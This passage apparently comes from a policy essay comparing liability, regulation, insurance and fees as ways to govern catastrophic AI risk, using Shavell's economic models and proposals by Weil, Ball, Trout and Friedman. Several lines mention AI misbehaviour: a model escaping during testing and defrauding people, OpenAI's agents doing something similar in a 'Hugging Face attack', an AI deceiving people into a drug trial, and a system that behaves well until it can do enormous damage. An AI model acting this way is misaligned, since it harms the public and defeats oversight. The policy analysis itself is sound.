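The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks policymakers should rely mainly on liability. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), he notes that some experts consider advanced AI an imminent threat to humanity while others consider such fears overblown. Legislators have to take a position on this before they impose an expensive rule, but they can pass a liability law without agreeing, because firms will pay a lot if AI turns out to be dangerous and little if it doesn't. Liability also gives firms a reason to use their own expertise and to take precautions that no regulator has thought of.

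Weil prefers strict liability because courts ask narrow questions when they judge negligence. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have used a lighter car. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system.

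Kretschmer and colleagues would also replace the EU's complicated high-risk rules with liability, divided according to where the problem comes from. Suppose a parking garage uses AI to read licence plates. If the country changes its plate design, the developer should be responsible for updating the system. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the garage should bear the loss. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and deployer would share liability for attempts to corrupt it. Both would have to correct unlawful results quickly. That duty works better for a false statement about a person than for an engineered pathogen, which nobody can correct. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that society may still want to ban some systems in advance.

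Ball doubts liability as well as regulation. He mainly objects to holding a developer liable for harm that customers do with its model. A phone company is not liable when a criminal uses its lines for fraud, and he expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, but a machine that can do almost any mental task has almost unlimited foreseeable misuses.

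He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, used models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target for a lawsuit, however small its part. If legislators leave the matter to the courts, judges and juries without expertise will set the first standards for AI, in whatever cases come before them.

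Ball does not extend this objection to a developer's own accidents. He wrote in 2025 that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and began to defraud people. OpenAI's agents did something similar in the Hugging Face attack.

Weil is right that legislators can pass a liability law without agreeing on the risk, but under strict liability the firm then has to estimate it, and the firms least worried about AI may be the most eager to build it. On Shavell's accident curve, a firm that thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it is takes so little care that an accident becomes ten times as likely as it should be, even if the firm can pay all the damages and is certain to be sued.

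A court applying negligence also needs an estimate of the risk, because due care depends on it. Firms and courts can learn from a long series of car crashes, but before the first catastrophe of its kind they may know no more than the regulator. If the loss would also exceed what the firm can pay, a better estimate will not fully correct the firm's incentives. Weil's separate proposal on damages tries to address this problem.

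### When the regulator knows something firms do not

Shavell extended his model to cases in which the regulator knows some things the parties don't. The possible harm in this version has two parts. One depends on a party's own circumstances, such as how much of a chemical it stores, and only that party knows it. The other is the same for everyone, such as a hidden danger in the chemical, and only the regulator knows it.

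In his example, a party's own part is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $90,000. The common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Parties know these three possibilities but not which is true, so they act roughly as if the common part were $10,000. Each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit.

| Common part of the harm | Best standard without liability | Best standard with liability |
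|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

The middle column gives the ideal care for a party of average danger. For example, if the common part is $20,000, the average harm is $65,000 and the ideal care is $87.80.

Liability greatly changes the best standard. If the common part is $0, parties overestimate the danger and the threat of damages already makes them careful enough, so the regulator should add no standard. If the common part is $20,000, parties underestimate the danger, and a standard of $81 makes the least dangerous 30 percent of them take more care.

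Liability alone still outperforms a standard alone in all three cases, because parties' own circumstances vary far more than the part they cannot see. A big enough surprise would reverse that ranking. If parties were sure that the common part was $10,000 when it was really $200,000, the total cost per party would be about $150 under liability alone and about $111 under the best standard, which is about $101.

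This version of the model assumes that the regulator does not tell the parties what it knows. Shavell justifies this by arguing that some information is too complex or technical to convey easily. When a regulator can publish a warning, firms can adjust their own care, and a stricter rule is less necessary.

Developers hold most of the information about the most advanced AI systems. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators worked at OpenAI's invitation, and California said its subpoena produced mostly public or redacted material, so outsiders saw largely what OpenAI chose to show them.

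Yet OpenAI did not immediately understand the records it had, and it needed about a week to trace the attack to its own agents. Ball observes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. In Shavell's basic model, by contrast, firms know exactly how dangerous their own activity is.

A regulator is more likely to have an advantage on dangers common to all developers. If one company discovers that a widely used safety test misses a certain kind of deception, every company using that test has the same problem. Ball notes that developers are reluctant to share such findings directly because they fear antitrust investigations. He proposes that a neutral private body collect the information, since firms might not trust a government agency with it. Either organization could learn things that no single developer knows, but only if developers hand over their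 findings. Without that access, a regulator has little basis for writing detailed technical rules, so it makes sense to give regulators the power to demand information before asking them to write such rules.

### Why liability can allow a lower standard

Shavell's model gives a reason to use both tools even when the regulator has no special knowledge. Under joint use, a party must meet the standard and must also pay for any harm it causes. It takes whichever level of care is higher, the standard or the amount that liability makes worthwhile. The standard therefore changes behaviour only among parties that would otherwise take less care, and the regulator should choose it with those parties in mind:

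1 = −p′(s) × (average harm among the parties the standard affects)

The table applies this to his three original cases. The average total costs follow from his formulas.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Standard of $86.12 alone | Both together | Standard under joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 | $76 |
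| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 | $86.12 |

In the first case, the standard affects only parties that might do $10,000 to $12,000 of harm. Their average is $11,000, for which the ideal spending on care is about $70. In the second, it affects parties that might do up to about $30,000 of harm. Their average is $20,000, for which the ideal spending is $76. A lower standard spares the safest parties some unnecessary spending, while liability keeps the more dangerous ones careful.

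In the third case, this reasoning pushes the standard all the way back up. Suppose the regulator tries $76. Liability is now so weak that the standard affects everyone who might do less than $40,000 of harm. Their average potential harm is $25,000, which calls for a standard of about $78. But a standard of $78 affects parties up to $50,000, whose average calls for about $80, and a standard of $80 affects everyone. The regulator is therefore back at $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no party takes more care than that.

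Shavell states these results as Propositions 4 and 5. Liability alone is best if injurers are certain to be sued and can all pay in full. If the incentives from liability are somewhat weaker, using both tools is best, with a lower regulatory standard than would be best under regulation alone. If those incentives are very weak, regulation alone does as well as both together.

Joint use saves very little in his example. It saves about a tenth of a cent per party compared with liability alone in the first case, and eight cents compared with the standard alone in the second. Running a second system could easily cost more than either amount.

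Using both tools helps more when the regulator has overlooked an unusual danger. Suppose a firm knows that it could do $1,000,000 of harm, but the regulator has set the $86.12 standard for parties whose potential harm averages $55,000. If the firm does only what the standard requires, the total cost is about $268. If it also expects to pay for all the harm, it has a reason to act on what it knows, so it spends $115.13 on care and the total falls to about $125.

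This benefit disappears if the firm has only $100,000 and a 50% chance of facing a suit. Liability would then make it spend $85.17, less than the standard requires. Even if the regulator knew about the danger but underestimated the harm tenfold, its standard of $92.10 would require more spending than liability does. A regulator therefore cannot defend a lenient rule on catastrophic risk by saying that firms can also be sued. When the possible harm is far beyond what firms can pay, the regulator should set the standard as if nobody could sue.

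Liability is still useful in such an industry because it gives victims whatever the firm has left and deters smaller accidents, some of which may have the same causes as the large ones.

### When firms cannot predict the courts

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to add a rule to liability. It applies even to firms that can pay in full and always face a suit. Under negligence, a firm has to choose its level of care before it knows what a court will demand. It therefore minimises

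C(x) + A(x)R(x)

where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is the expected cost of accidents, and R(x) is the chance that a court will consider x too little. More care makes accidents less costly on average and also makes the firm less likely to be liable for them. But the firm cares less about preventing accidents if it may escape liability anyway, so the overall effect of uncertainty can go either way.

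Suppose a party might do $55,000 of harm and would ideally spend $86.12 on care. If the amount a court will require is equally likely to be anything within $2 of that figure, the party spends $88.12, because the extra $2 removes all risk of liability. If the required amount could be as much as $20 above or below the ideal, removing all risk would cost too much, so the party spends only about $84. An accident is then 24% more likely than it would be with ideal care.

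A minimum standard can correct the second mistake. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a court never demands less than the regulator does, so a minimum rules out the lowest demands and makes the party more cautious. In this example, a minimum of $76.12 is just enough to raise the party's care to the ideal $86.12. If the regulator set the minimum at $86.12, the party would spend about $89. If the party could already predict the court's demand to within $2, a minimum could not help, because the party would already be too careful.

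In the 1980s, Kolstad and colleagues wrote that there was great uncertainty about due care in genetic engineering but little in car accidents. AI is closer to genetic engineering, since courts have decided few cases about it. Kolstad and colleagues also suggested using regulation alone when a harm is so new that nobody understands its consequences but people suspect they could be catastrophic, because victims might have no chance of winning a suit.

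In a comment, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the proof by Kolstad and colleagues, who had multiplied the chance of liability by the average harm from all accidents. Courts may demand more care when an accident is worse, so the average harm in the cases that firms lose may differ from the overall average. The results hold if courts set damages equal to the harm that was expected in advance and if the chance of an accident does not depend on whatever makes the court's view uncertain.

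Schmitz later raised a more basic objection. In this model, a rule can repair an unpredictable negligence system. But the regulator also knows the ideal level of care and can enforce it, so it could simply order that level, and society would not need liability.

### Rich and poor injurers

Schmitz also showed that Shavell's case for joint use depends on courts failing to correct for injurers who escape suit. If an injurer has $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, a court could correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/0.65, or about 1.54. Liability would then produce ideal care for any harm up to $45,500, and the average total cost would fall to $95.56, below the $96.04 under joint use.

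Adding a standard would now make things worse. A standard below $84.23 would affect only parties whose care was already ideal, while a higher one would affect everybody, so liability would have no further effect. Schmitz proved that whenever all injurers have the same assets and courts scale damages this way, the better of the two tools alone does at least as well as both together.

The result changes if some injurers are richer than others. Suppose 80% of the parties in Shavell's example have no assets, while the other 20% can pay in full and always face a suit. Liability alone would give the poor parties no reason to take care. A standard of $86.12 makes everyone take some care, and adding liability makes the more dangerous rich parties take more, which lowers the rich group's average total cost by about 41 cents. The best standard then falls slightly, to about $85.66, because liability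 already induces those parties to take more care.

AI developers also differ greatly in wealth, from Alphabet to start-ups such as Mistral. A common standard combined with liability therefore makes sense for accidents that Alphabet could pay for and Mistral could not. Schmitz considers applying the standard only to poor firms and relying on liability for rich ones, but notes that this might violate the principle of equal treatment. Exempting rich firms would also fail for harms that would bankrupt even Alphabet, so a standard aimed at those harms should cover every developer that could cause them.

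### Should obeying the rule protect a firm from suits?

When regulation and liability are used together, a firm that meets the regulator's standard can still be liable for harm it causes. Shavell described this as the general legal principle in 1983, and Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted compliance with a regulator's standard as a complete defence to negligence. A compliance shield would make compliance a complete defence, at least for some claims.

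American law now has exceptions to the general principle. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided 7–2 on 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered claims that the maker of the weedkiller Roundup should have warned of cancer. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) reports that federal law bars such claims if the Environmental Protection Agency has registered the pesticide and approved its label without a cancer warning. The law firm Dechert notes that the Court relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which had protected makers of approved medical devices. The Court refused drug makers similar protection in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

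Shavell opposes a general shield because regulators check fewer precautions than courts do. An inspector who visits many restaurants can check only a few precautions in each, while a court that investigates one fire can go into much more detail. If obeying the fire code protected restaurants from liability, they would have less reason to take precautions that the code leaves out. A shield also gives firms less reason to act on dangers they discover after approval, and it makes regulatory capture more profitable, since a firm that obtains a weak rule also obtains immunity.

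The economic case for a shield starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider products whose makers receive only part of the benefit to society. A safe firm may abandon such a product for fear that a court will wrongly find it negligent. A regulator can reassure the firm by deciding in advance that its design is safe enough without extra precautions.

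How far a regulator's decision that a firm is safe should shield it from liability depends on what happens when the regulator is wrong. Suppose an unsafe product made without precautions causes expected harm of 10. If its benefit to society is 15, it still does more good than harm, and firms that the regulator has classified as safe should get a full shield. If the benefit is 8, society is better off without the unsafe product, so those firms should still face reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a full shield might suit vaccines but not aircraft.

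A full shield is much harder to justify on this test when a catastrophe is possible. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic is an expected harm of $10 billion. To pass, the product would have to be worth more than that to society even without precautions. The model also leaves out firms that cannot pay.

Ball proposes protecting AI developers from some tort suits if they meet safety standards set by private bodies. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Developers that passed their body's yearly audits would be immune from tort suits over harm done by people misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Because developers might choose the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would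 lose its immunity. The immunity would not cover accidents with a developer's own use of its models, such as a model escaping during testing.

A legislature that grants a shield from liability should also raise the standard. In Shavell's first case, the best standard is $70 because liability makes most parties spend more than that. If meeting the standard gave immunity, nobody would spend more than $70, and the average total cost would rise from $94.73 to about $120. The standard would have to go back up to $86.12. Ball's plan is consistent with this, since it requires certified developers to meet a heightened standard of care.

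Ball also suggests that the shield could apply only to incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would still have a strong financial reason to prevent misuse above the limit, but a start-up with $30 million would not, because it could not pay such a claim with or without the shield.

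## Ways to make liability reach catastrophic losses

Legal scholars and economists have proposed several ways to make firms answer for losses larger than they can pay. Some proposals increase the money available to pay damages, which raises y in Shavell's model. Others change what the firm pays for or when it pays.

Suppose an AI developer has $1 billion in assets. Its work over the next year has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Even if the developer is sure to be sued, it expects to pay $1 million for the accident but only $100,000 for the catastrophe, because it cannot lose more than the $1 billion it owns. Ordinary liability therefore leaves out about 99% of the expected harm.

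### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A state can set a minimum asset requirement, which bars people from a dangerous activity unless they own enough to pay for much of the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed such rules assuming that the state can see what people own but not how careful they are. The requirement excludes the people who would take the least care and have the least reason to ask whether the activity is worth its risks, but it also excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm.

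Shavell shows that a minimum asset requirement is worth having if and only if the average benefit people get from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The best minimum is always below the harm, h. Someone whose assets fall just short of h already has almost the right incentives, so excluding that person prevents very little harm and may block a useful activity.

In this model, the rule does not make firms that meet it more careful. It could if firms responded by raising capital, as they do in an earlier model by Pitchford that Shavell cites. But if the developer in the example raised its assets from $1 billion to $10 billion, its expected payment for the catastrophe would rise only to $1 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

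Compulsory insurance lets a firm with few assets stay in the activity if an insurer will cover it. Shavell's example is a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. A policy that pays up to $500,000 costs $5,000 at an actuarially fair price, so the person has to weigh more of the harm before taking up the activity. Insurance can also improve care. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves the uninsured person $100, but it takes $500 off the premium if the insurer can observe the precaution.

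If the insurer cannot observe care, insurance usually makes people less careful. The premium adds to the problem, since a person with $100,000 who spends $10,000 on full cover has only $90,000 left to lose. Shavell finds that a minimum asset rule may work better than requiring full cover in this case. Requiring full cover also shuts out anyone who cannot pay the $10,000 premium in advance, even if the activity would later earn them more.

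Insurance does not correct for injurers who escape suit. In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 harm and a 50% chance of suit, full insurance with a premium that reflected care would raise spending on care from $85.17 to $108.20. The chance of an accident would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000, but the ideal is 1 in 100,000. If nobody ever sued, liability insurance would cost nothing and would not affect spending on care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) make this objection to a draft report on AI policy for California, which had suggested that insurance without liability would make companies bear their own costs.

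Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would require AI developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could deploy a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. Weil admits that this is partly ex ante regulation. The same is true of any asset or insurance requirement, including the Texas bonds for oil producers, because firms have to meet it before starting work and an official has to stop those that don't.

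### What insurers will cover

No insurer sells $1 trillion of cover to one company. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would provide at most about $20 billion. If the developer in the example bought that much cover at a fair price, it would pay about $2.1 million for its catastrophic risk, which is 21 times what it pays without insurance but only 2% of the expected harm.

AI insurance is far below that limit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat, using material public in May 2026. The two AI liability policies for which it lists limits pay up to $25 million, from Armilla, and $50 million, from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Insurers advertise cover for chatbots that make things up, copyright infringement, and models that grow less accurate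 over time, but the contracts may cover less than advertised.

Other insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to general liability policies that excludes harm arising from generative AI. The wording comes from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors' liability or professional errors. AIG, Great American and Cincinnati Financial have also filed exclusions.

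Many older policies do not mention AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in these policies, and that insurers charge nothing extra for it. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, as Trout notes, so a business may be covered for an AI accident today but lose that cover at the next renewal. Even now, policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

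Leung and colleagues found no insurance product designed for losses that hit many insured businesses at once because a widely used AI model failed. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $250 million in a year. If every customer relies on the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, which makes such a failure a realistic danger. They advise insurers to exclude this risk for now.

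Insurers that exclude catastrophic losses protect themselves but leave their customers exposed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without that cover. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) fears that something similar could happen after an AI catastrophe. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much insurance as they need, even for harms far smaller than the ones experts warn about.

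### The nuclear pool

In the 1950s, the general view was that nobody would build commercial nuclear plants without a limit on liability, so Congress set one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, the operator of a reactor takes on all liability to the public for an accident, so victims do not have to work out whether a supplier was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict.

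The money comes in layers. The amounts below are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | Insurers | $500 million |
| Charge after an accident, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | All operators | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on that charge | All operators | About $750 million |
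| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

No single utility could easily pay $16.3 billion, so the pool greatly increases the money available to victims. It does much less to deter the operator that causes the accident, because that operator pays the same charge per reactor as every other operator, about $166 million with the surcharge. If its reactor caused $16 billion of harm, it would pay about 1% of the damages, although it would probably also lose the plant.

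Every other operator also has about $166 million per reactor at stake, so each has a reason to monitor the rest. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how they do it. Utilities that belong to the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute reported them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

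No accident has yet required the operators' layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million. They quickly paid evacuated families, some of whom returned what they had not spent. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors, would be capped at $47.8 billion. Operators would pay their charge in yearly instalments, which could take more than six years. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause.

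Trout wants a similar system for the most advanced AI. Developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophe, and they would have to insure against them. He would cap this liability well above what a developer could pay by itself. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. With a $200 billion cap, the developer in the example would pay $20 million for a catastrophic risk of $100 million, provided it could find an insurer.

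Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so strict rules can control the risk above the cap. Nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the very worst outcomes. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is mainly a way to compensate victims. American reactors have a good record, but their operators have also had to satisfy a demanding federal regulator, so the record does not settle the dispute. Operators must also join the scheme to get a licence, so here too the state imposes a condition before anyone runs a reactor.

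### Insurers as private regulators

Trout thinks insurance could make AI companies safer even when they can afford to pay the damages. A lab that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the results. An insurer that covers every leading lab would save money whenever that research prevented an accident at any of them. It could also refuse to cover a lab that skipped basic safeguards.

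Trout would therefore require the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance each against named catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons. They could not use a "captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. From conversations with insurers, he expects cover of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and cover much above $500 million to be unavailable. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Nuclear sites pay an average of $1.5 million, or 0.3%, for $500 million of cover. If insurers refused to sell, he would encourage the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Failing that, the state could force insurers to offer the cover jointly.

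A $2 billion policy hardly changes how much a company worth hundreds of billions has to lose. If Trout's plan works, it will be because of the conditions the insurer sets before it agrees to provide cover, which amount to ex ante regulation by a private body.

Cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers would be good at getting companies to reduce risk. In 2012, American officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security practices and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, report that most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, so a company could truthfully say that it used two-step logins without mentioning old accounts that lacked them. Better security therefore did little to reduce a company's premium. Insurers did not expect the surge in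 ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Some may also have avoided collecting details of attacks for fear that plaintiffs would use them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess and want the government to start requiring incident reports, audits and tests.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on certain safeguards to require of customers. He adds that even a crude premium discourages activity. An insurer that charged the delivery firm for each round, without checking its mirrors, would not make the vans safer, but it could lead the firm to drop the unprofitable third round. Most safety standards make an activity safer without reducing how much of it is done, so crude insurance and a good standard could complement each other.

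Insurers can sometimes judge a new danger well. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, compared with 1 in 20,000 in a government report. The insurers were much closer to the actual rate. But past claims soon become a poor guide to the risks of AI agents, which change much faster than reactors. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks these agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

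The evidence does not favour insurance in general. Competing cyber insurers did little for security, while the nuclear insurers that Trout praises had little or no competition and worked alongside a strong regulator. AI insurance today looks more like cyber insurance, with several young companies competing to sell small policies. Trout joined one of those companies, though he says he had already finished his research. He and his critics agree that the market will not govern AI well without government intervention.

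Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a problem that accurate premiums would not solve. If AI companies were strictly liable for injuries, their insurers would often pay for losses that the victims' own health insurance already covers, and customers would pay for both policies, one of them through higher prices. Because it is hard to prove what went wrong inside an AI system, strict liability might prevent more accidents than negligence liability and still leave the public worse off. This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, but a weaker one to a requirement limited to catastrophes, where the duplicate cover would be a small part of the total and deterrence matters more.

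### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other leading labs pay whatever damages the responsible lab cannot. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states similarly require insurers to contribute to a fund that pays claims against insolvent competitors.

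Suppose five labs have $100 billion each, and one of them has a 1% chance of causing a $400 billion disaster. The victims would get $100 billion under ordinary liability but all $400 billion under Friedman's plan, with each of the four rivals paying $75 billion if their shares are equal. The responsible lab loses $100 billion either way, so its incentives do not change. But each rival expects to lose $750 million from the risk that lab creates. Together the rivals expect to lose $3 billion, which is the part of the expected harm that the responsible lab ignores.

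The rivals would have to act together to make full use of this incentive. A $1 billion safety tool that removed the risk would be worth $3 billion to the four of them but only $750 million to any one, so none would pay for it alone. Friedman expects labs to make safety agreements, share tools and audit each other, and suggests that the law exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. He also recognizes that a lab might take more risks if others will pay for its mistakes. His main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible lab has used up all its assets. But he hesitates over this rule because bankruptcy could pass a lab's staff and technology to a less careful owner.

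Without such agreements, splitting the cost of a failure between labs could make a race worse. In Tan's model, making only the leader liable for a $100 billion payment raises the value at which both rivals rush to deploy from $10 billion to $35 billion. If the follower must contribute $50 billion after the same failure, holding back saves a lab only half as much, so the threshold falls to $22.5 billion.

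Friedman's plan is close to ordinary liability because no one pays until after the harm, so it shares some of liability's limits. If courts rarely hold labs liable, their rivals have little to fear. The five labs also have only $500 billion between them, which would not cover the $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. A disaster of that size could also destroy much of every AI company's valuation.

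### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal does not require anyone to pay for the catastrophe itself. He would add punitive damages to smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A firm that can pay for the small accident would then also pay for the catastrophic risk it had been running. The extra award should be

(chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) / chance of a payable accident

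In the example, punitive damages are 0.01% of $1 trillion divided by 1%, or $10 billion, which is 100 times the compensation. A developer that causes the $100 million accident would therefore owe $10.1 billion in total. The ordinary 1/q multiplier fails for catastrophes because the firm already loses everything it has and can't pay more. Weil avoids this problem by applying the multiplier to an accident that leaves the firm with money.

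Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. He would give each victim a further $20 million, 200 times their compensation. These extra awards cover the whole risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, they would have to total $20 billion. Awards this large would at least give victims a strong reason to sue.

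American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few AI accidents would involve. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, but neither can remove constitutional limits. A punitive award of nine times the compensation, just inside the Supreme Court's guideline, would be $900 million. The developer would then expect to pay $9 million for a catastrophic risk of $100 million. The Court did allow a much higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where it let stand a punitive award of $10 million on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But that case involved deliberate bad faith and came ten years before the guideline.

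The developer also has to be able to pay. With $1 billion, it would go bankrupt after paying about a tenth of the $10.1 billion. In general, the method works only if the ratio of accidents the firm can pay for to catastrophes is at least the ratio of the catastrophic harm to the firm's assets. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, such accidents must be about ten times as likely as the catastrophe if the firm has $100 billion, and about 1,000 times as likely if it has $1 billion. Insurance might help, but California, home to many of the leading labs, does not let insurers pay punitive damages.

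A firm might also respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Whether this is profitable depends on how the court sets the award. The table assumes that the developer has enough money to pay the award.

| What the developer does | Fall in expected harm | Its saving if the award stays at $10 billion | Its saving if the court recalculates the award |
|---|---|---|---|
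| Halves the chance of the $100 million accident | $0.5 million | $50.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Halves the chance of the catastrophe | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

If courts use one figure for the whole industry, the developer gains a great deal by suppressing small accidents and nothing by preventing the catastrophe. If they recalculate the award for each developer, its incentives are exactly right. But the court must then notice that small accidents have become rarer while the larger danger has not changed, and double the award to $20 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if small accidents give little warning of large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give no such warning.

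Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could make such estimates consistently. He suspects that developers would find spending on lawyers less risky than spending on safety. Weil answers that a regulator also has to estimate the risk, and with less evidence, because it must do so before any system has failed.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments already pay for many disasters, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims or let a vital industry collapse. An AI developer therefore gets some protection from the state for free. Trout proposes charging developers for this protection. Before training a model above a certain size, a developer would pay the government a fee equal to the expected harm from disasters too large to insure, and the government would cover claims from those disasters.

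In the example, the fee would be $100 million. Weil's punitive damages would cost the developer the same on average, but as a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. A firm with $1 billion could pay the fee but not the award. The fee also needs no lawsuit, no warning accident and no exception to the limits on punitive damages. It can even apply to the risk of human extinction, but only as a tax on dangerous activity and not as insurance, because no government would be left to pay claims.

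A flat fee would do little for safety. The government used to charge nuclear plants for similar protection according to their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had built it. Trout wants to set the AI fee from regular surveys of experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict what the others would say. Experts whose answers were more common than the group predicted would earn a reward. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could leave out a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee.

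Trout recommends that the fee rise with the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The fee also has to fall when a developer makes its system safer. Otherwise, a careful developer and a careless one that used the same computing power would pay the same amount, which would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees.

Some of the revenue would go to safety research that helps every developer. Developers would contribute to projects, and the government would add enough to bring each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four labs gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one lab gave the full $4 million. This rewards projects that many labs find useful, though the government would have to stop labs from trading contributions to attract public money.

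The fee is ex ante regulation in the form of a price, and its accuracy depends on the experts' estimate of the risk. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001% when it is really 0.01%, the developer pays $10 million instead of $100 million. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. He does not expect the fee to replace safety rules, but thinks better risk estimates would make good rules easier to write.

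## What present AI law relies on

Trout's fee for uninsurable risks remains a proposal. In the United States, AI developers are subject mainly to ordinary tort law, though three states also require them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. The European Union relies more on safety duties backed by large fines, and a new directive makes software developers strictly liable for defective products.

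### American tort law

Tort law applies to AI developers without any new statute. Anyone a developer foreseeably injures through negligence can sue, and compensation has no fixed cap beyond what the developer can pay.

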